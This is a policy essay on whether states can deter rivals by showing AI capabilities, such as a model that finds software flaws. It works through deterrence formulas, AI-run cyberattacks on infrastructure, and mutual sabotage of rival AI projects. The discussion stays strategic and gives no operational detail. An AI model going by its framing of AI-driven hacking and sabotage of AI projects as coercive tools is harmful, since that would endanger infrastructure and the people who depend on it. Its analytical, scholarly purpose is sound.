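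Gizmodo, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic about its restrictions on Glasswing participants. He argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent danger. Anthropic then loosened the rules on sharing findings. Disclosure had led to demands for more disclosure. A government that displayed such a model as a threat might face similar demands from its own allies and companies, since they would want to know whether their systems had the same flaws.

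Other American measures are less closely tied to April's announcement. In June Garrity said he thought a recent executive order on AI innovation and security addressed the same problems he had found in Anthropic's ledger, but he didn't say that Mythos Preview had prompted it. That month Anthropic also suspended access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a few days after releasing them. *Anthropic's Mythos AI finds no serious bugs in Zcash after forgery fix*, from the cryptocurrency news site LeoDex, attributes the suspension to a US export-control directive that cited national security. LeoDex is a weak source for the US government's motives, and it doesn't connect the directive with April's announcement. If the report is right, the government was reacting to the release of a model that foreigners could use, rather than to a demonstration of a model they couldn't use.

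China's response is the most relevant to deterrence, because China is the rival an American demonstration would most likely be meant to impress. In September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Beijing confirmed the talks. But the agreement came more than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two governments were also negotiating about trade. By then several American companies had shown similar or better models, some of which had broken into real systems. China may have been responding to any of these developments or to none of them. Even if the Mythos Preview announcement did influence Beijing, the agreement would not show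 that China was deterred, because Anthropic had not asked it to refrain from anything.

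## When could showing an AI capability deter a rival?

A government that wants to deter a rival has to say what the rival must not do. Suppose the official tells the minister after his second visit that his government will stop the waterworks if the neighbour seizes a disputed island. The minister has already watched a model find a new flaw overnight in a program he chose himself, so he has little doubt that the model is good. But the neighbour's decision also depends on things that a demonstration of skill can't show.

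### What the neighbour has to believe

For the threat to work, the neighbour has to believe six things:

1. The capability is real.
2. The neighbour can't counter it before it matters.
3. The neighbour can't soon match it.
4. The capability could damage something the neighbour values.
5. The other government would carry out its threat.
6. The other government will hold back if the neighbour does.

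A short formula connects them. Let g be what the neighbour would gain by taking the island, D the damage the capability would do, and r the chance that it still works when the time comes. Let x be the chance that the other government uses it if the neighbour takes the island, and y the chance that it uses it anyway. All five are the neighbour's own estimates. Taking the island adds (x − y)rD to the damage the neighbour expects, so the threat deters it only if

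(x − y)rD > g.

In the earlier example, g was 10, D was 100, x was 0.25 and y was zero, so the threat worked only if r was above 0.4.

A countermeasure lowers r only if the neighbour can finish it before the crisis ends. If the neighbour matches the model, that also lowers r, and it lowers x because the official's government then has something to lose by starting.

The damage D depends on what the neighbour's leaders care about. A ruler who could tolerate a week without running water might worry far more about losing the records he uses to pay his police. He can't tell from a high score on a hacking test which of these is at risk. Naming the target would make that clear, but he would then also know what to protect.

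Every threat includes a promise that nothing will happen if the other side obeys. If the neighbour thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its pumps will stop no matter what it does, y is 0.2, and it gains very little by obeying.

The use-and-lose problem is that proving a capability is real makes it easier to counter. Copying does similar harm more slowly. Suppose AI avoided these problems, so that everyone believed the demonstration and r stayed at 1 for good. With x at 0.25 and y at 0.2, the left side of the formula would still be only 5, and the neighbour would take the island.

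### Why a demonstration goes stale

AI demonstrations go out of date sooner than missile tests because both the models and their targets keep changing. A missile that flew far enough last year to reach a rival's capital can probably still reach it.

Suppose the model gets into the ministry's systems in 70 percent of attempts in April, and each month's repairs cut its success rate by a fifth. By October it would succeed in about 18 percent of attempts (0.7 × 0.8⁶). By then the official's government may have a better model that again succeeds 70 percent of the time, but the neighbour won't have seen it.

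An old demonstration can therefore make a state look much weaker than it is. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a US government contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws. The systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws one year and 86 percent the next. A rival that had seen only the first result would have badly underestimated the second year's systems.

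A government could respond by repeating the demonstration, but each repeat gives the rival more to study. Regular demonstrations also create expectations. If a government displays its best model every spring and then skips a year, it may seem to have nothing new, even if it is only being careful. And a series of demonstrations reveals how fast the models are improving, which may frighten a rival more than any single result.

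### Reprisal from a model that keeps finding flaws

Bahrami and colleagues call the use-and-lose argument the "signaling paradox." They believe AI can resolve it, because a state could deter a rival by showing that its supply of exploits won't run out.

But a demonstration may also prompt the rival to adopt equal tools, and Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that AI speeds up patching too. They expect attackers to keep the advantage for now. Attackers choose when and where to strike, while defenders have to get new tools through procurement and compliance rules, and institutions haven't yet worked out how to use AI in defence. These are good reasons to expect slow repairs across an economy. They apply less to a ministry that has just received a threat and has its government's full attention. (Daria Bahrami works for Dreadnode, a company that builds AI systems for offensive hacking.)

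Bahrami and colleagues make the larger claim that AI-enabled cyberattacks are coming to rival physical force. They compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. People usually regard the effects of hacking as temporary because engineers can restart machines and restore data, but the damage builds up if attacks outpace repairs. If a model stops 50 pumping stations a day and engineers restart 30, 200 are out of action after ten days. If the engineers can restart 60 a day, they clear each day's damage before the next. Recovery is much slower if the attack damages heavy equipment, because the largest transformers on a power grid take from 18 months to three years to replace.

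The comparison is useful, but the attack rate would probably fall over time. Engineers who have restarted a station can keep it off the internet and run it manually, so the model has fewer targets each day. Bahrami and colleagues' example, a long AI-run attack on a regional power grid, is hypothetical, and they found no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic campaign in public sources.

Bahrami and colleagues' best evidence that a revealed ability can last is a pair of cyberattacks on Iran's petrol stations, both of which they attribute to Israel. The first, in October 2021, disabled about 80 percent of the country's more than 4,300 stations. The second, in December 2023, disabled about 70 percent, after Iran had had two years to improve its defences. They think AI helps Israel maintain access to so many Iranian networks, but they don't describe any use of AI in these two attacks.

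The same case illustrates why lasting ability may not be enough. Bahrami and colleagues describe the later attack as retaliation for aggression by Iran's allies, so the earlier attack evidently hadn't stopped such aggression. They found no confirmed change in Iranian behaviour after any of the operations. They still argue that once AI has fixed the other weaknesses of cyber weapons, the power to coerce will follow. This is the weakest step in their argument, because although reliable weapons raise r and D, a rival may still doubt that the sender will use them, or expect the sender to use them whatever the rival does.

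If hacking could do as much harm as bombing, the victim would have as much reason to retaliate as after a bombing, so the sender would be as hesitant to hack as to bomb. A large increase in D could therefore come with a fall in x.

Krishnan (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, a War on the Rocks article, that Claude Mythos Preview "calls into question all prior cyber deterrence logic." American policy assumed that the most capable hackers worked for states, which could restrain one another by getting into each other's networks. A model that almost anyone might soon use undermines this assumption. Attackers need only one flaw that defenders haven't fixed, and Krishnan thinks AI-assisted defence can't catch up before similar models spread. Anthropic expected them to spread within six to 18 months.

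Most of this concerns how to deter hackers, not how a state could use hacking to deter a rival. A gang with a good model is hard to deter because it has no infrastructure, such as waterworks, to threaten and may be hard to identify. But that doesn't give any state a better threat. If everyone has such a model within 18 months, a state that shows one off is showing its rivals something they will soon have too. Nuclear weapons, to which Krishnan compares Mythos Preview, never had this problem to the same degree, and nobody could protect a city against them the way a patch protects software.

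Software makers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws the model found, and he also takes this as proof that patching has failed. But Anthropic hadn't yet told the makers about most of those flaws.

However, Krishnan may be right that criminals will gain coercive power. A ransomware gang asks for money, which the victim can usually pay, and offers to restore the victim's data in return. A government that tells a rival to give up an island asks for much more and has less to offer.

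### Defence that makes an attack pointless

A state could instead use AI to convince its rival that an attack would fail. This is deterrence by denial, and it doesn't have to meet several of the conditions. The rival needn't believe that anyone will retaliate, and it gains from restraint because it saves the resources an attack would take. It also doesn't matter much if the rival has equally good defences, provided the rival can't use the same model to find weaknesses the defender missed.

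Revealing a defence also doesn't always weaken it. A ministry that has repaired ten thousand flaws can announce it, because the repairs will still work. But an AI monitor that recognises intruders by their behaviour is more like the Go programs, because an attacker who can practise against it may find out what it misses. The ministry could reveal that it has such a monitor but should be careful about letting anyone test it.

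Fixing enough flaws to deter a rival is harder. In the contest that Bahrami and colleagues describe, the AI systems patched 68 percent of the planted flaws. Suppose a waterworks has ten flaws, any of which would let an intruder in, and an AI system has a 68 percent chance of fixing each. The chance that it fixes all ten is 0.68¹⁰, or about 2 percent. To have an even chance of fixing all ten, it would need about a 93 percent chance of fixing each. The attacker still has to find a remaining flaw, but a rival with a capable model may well expect to find one.

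Quick recovery may be easier to demonstrate. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its cyberattacks on communications and energy did limited damage and the Ukrainians soon recovered. A ministry could invite foreign attachés to watch its engineers run the waterworks by hand for a weekend. The visitors would learn that stopping the pumps remotely would achieve little, and their own engineers couldn't do much to change that.

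Defence can also frighten a rival if it protects a state from retaliation, because a state that could stop every nuclear missile might feel free to attack. Generous and colleagues suggest that the United States could respond to breakthroughs in defence by preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single advance would defeat them all. They warn that this could start an arms race.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

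Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply deterrence to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might be able to dominate every other state, so they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close. If each side knows the other would do this, neither has much reason to try to become the only one with it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

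A state would begin by spying on the project, then sabotage it covertly, then attack its computers openly, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues include zero-days among the covert methods.

Those covert means are use-and-lose capabilities. A state that proved it could spoil a rival's training run would prompt the rival's engineers to look for the way in. An AI company has few enough machines to search thoroughly, even if its security had been poor. If the state keeps its sabotage secret, the rival may blame its own staff, as Iran did at Natanz, and carry on training.

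The threat of physical attack survives disclosure. Everyone already knows that the great powers have missiles, and a data centre can't be patched against them the way software can be patched against a cyber weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be moved underground easily. Over several years a government might disperse or bury them, but in a crisis r would be close to 1. The difficulty is x, because bombing another nuclear power's territory could start a nuclear war, so the rival may doubt that anyone would do it.

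MAIM therefore combines covert attacks, which a state might readily use but can't safely show, with physical attacks, which it can show but might not dare to use. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of ballistic attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A model that is good at finding flaws could make projects that resistant by helping its own developer find them before rivals do.

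### Objections and replies

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of hype about how military AI will affect deterrence. Other critics object to particular steps in the argument for MAIM, and Hendrycks and Khoja have answered several of these objections.

One objection is that the threat may not cost the rival enough. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or someone sabotages it, so it might as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 units to a state, trying to build it costs 10, and sabotage would stop it 80 percent of the time. Trying is then worth

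0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 units,

and giving up is worth nothing. The state will try unless sabotage is more than 90 percent likely to succeed, or does other harm as well. If successful sabotage also did 20 units of damage elsewhere, trying would be worth 20 − 10 − 16, or minus 6, and the state would give up.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that won't give up. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring every warning. This is a reasonable argument that the threat could slow a rival down, which is a smaller achievement than deterring it.

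Other critics doubt that states could see the AI projects they were threatening to sabotage. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a further assumption, that there is some level of progress rivals can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold worries that sudden advances could catch a rival unprepared.

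Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that states under threat would have a reason to accept inspections. They may be right about both. But even if MAIM doesn't cause the poor visibility, a threat to act when a rival reaches a certain point works badly if nobody can tell when the rival has got there.

They propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. David Abecassis objects that this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that vague lines can also deter. Their example is the US power grid. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and nobody has taken the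 grid down. However, a rival may have had no reason to do so in peacetime, and the hints evidently didn't stop the Volt Typhoon hackers from getting into American energy networks.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the comparison with nuclear weapons because sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation and harder to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. A state would act before its rival succeeded, and the fear of sabotage could discourage a project even if nobody could identify the saboteur. That is true of sabotage meant only to stop a project, but an anonymous saboteur can't easily make a demand or promise to stop once the rival complies.

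Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if words fail, a state could use early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. This raises the use-and-lose problem again, because a rival that notices a covert attack also learns what to repair. A state that communicates this way therefore uses up its milder options first, and may end up threatening air strikes sooner than it intended.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, has since estimated how likely the whole sequence is, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about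 25 percent. The inputs are one person's judgment, but they show how a series of fairly likely steps can be unlikely as a whole.

Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work might prefer AI companies not to adopt the strictest security, because rivals who could still use cyberattacks would have less need of missiles. But weaker security would also make theft easier, and the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted, who put deterring theft and sabotage first, wanted roughly the opposite.

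### A demonstration that invites an attack

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how a convincing demonstration could backfire. If other governments come to believe that AI will let the United States threaten their survival, they may attack before it can. They could do this even if they were wrong about the technology, and Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could give any country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way against every rival indefinitely.

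Disclosure can prevent a war that would start because one side misjudged the other's present strength, but it may not prevent one over a coming change in strength. Suppose the official's government and its neighbour are dividing 100 units of value, of which 10 are available this year and 90 later. They are equally strong, so the neighbour would have an even chance of winning everything in a war, but it would lose 15 units by fighting, whatever the outcome. Fighting is therefore worth 35 units to it on average (half of 100, minus 15). It prefers to settle, because a peaceful half share is worth 50.

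Now suppose both sides know that AI will make the official's government much stronger next year. That government can offer the neighbour all 10 of this year's units. It can also promise a share of the other 90, but next year it will have no reason to keep the promise, and the neighbour will be too weak to enforce it. The neighbour does better by fighting now for 35 than by accepting 10. Patell and Guest cite the political scientist Robert Powell for the general result that bargaining can fail in this way even when both sides have complete information.

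A demonstration can lead to war by making such a shift seem more likely. If the neighbour thinks the shift has a 30 percent chance of happening, waiting is worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38, and the neighbour waits. If the official's display raises that estimate to 50 percent, waiting is worth only 30, and the neighbour attacks, leaving the official's government worse off even though the display was convincing.

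This danger is greater for AI than for exploits. An exploit suggests what else the sender has now, but a model much better than last year's also suggests what next year's may do. The danger is greatest after the rival has seen where the technology is heading and before the sender can use it to defend itself. Generous and colleagues worry that a lead of only several months could provoke strikes on AI infrastructure. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider preventive conflict most likely, but they also cite researchers who think it improbable.

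A rival would expect the worst only if it believed three things: that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, and that the United States would use it to destroy other governments. Suppose the rival gives each a 50 percent chance, independent of the others. The combined chance is 12.5 percent. If a demonstration raises the first two chances to 90 percent each, the combined chance rises to about 40 percent. To bring it back to 12.5 percent, the United States would have to persuade the rival that the third chance is only about 15 percent.

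It is difficult for a government to convince a rival of its good intentions, because the usual costly signals don't work well here. A peaceful government might spend a lot of money to prove its intentions, but an aggressive one would spend as much to be left alone while it grew stronger. A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, but a government that dominated the world might not care about its reputation. Its leaders could also change, or grow more aggressive as their power increased.

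Patell and Guest see more hope in measures that would make breaking the promise costly or impossible. A government could place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it attacked, although the assets might be small compared with what it could gain. It could also build AI systems that refuse to help overthrow other governments. Rivals would then need to check that these systems would refuse and that the government had no others hidden. Such checks might reveal how to build the systems, which would bring back the problem of copying.

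Hendrycks and Khoja assume that states can't trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the chance of building trust deliberately, and argue that several imperfect measures together might be enough when a rival is unsure about all three beliefs. Delaney thinks such commitments could help a little, but finds it hard to imagine what the United States could do now that would bind it after it had won. His doubt seems justified in that extreme case. But partial reassurance may be enough when a government shows a more modest capability and makes a limited demand.

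### The conditions applied to each capability

The entries below are judgments. They assume that the rival has good engineers and its own AI industry, and that the demonstration is good enough to be worth watching.

| What a state shows | Believed? | Hard to counter? | Hard to match? | Threatens something valued? | Would the state act? | Is restraint rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exploit, whoever found it | Yes | For days or weeks at a well-run target | Not important | Yes, if it shows the target | Plausible for limited harm | Only if the rival trusts the sender |
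| A model that finds flaws | Yes, but needs repeating | While it outpaces repairs | For months | Unclear unless the sender names a target | Plausible for limited harm | Only if the rival trusts the sender |
| AI-improved defence | Partly | Repairs last; monitors may not | Not important | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, the rival saves the cost of attacking |
| A way to track submarines | Yes | For years, if the trace is hard to hide | Uncertain | Yes, perhaps too much | Mainly in a major war | Doubtful; the rival may fear a first strike |
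| A drone that beats human pilots | Yes | Until someone finds its weak point | Uncertain | Yes, the rival's forces | Likely in a war | Yes, if the drone only defends |
| Covert sabotage of an AI project | Only if revealed | No, once revealed | Not important | Yes | Likely | Only if both sides hold back |
| Physical attack on an AI project | Yes | For years | Rivals may already have it | Yes | Doubtful, because of the risk of war | Only if both sides hold back |
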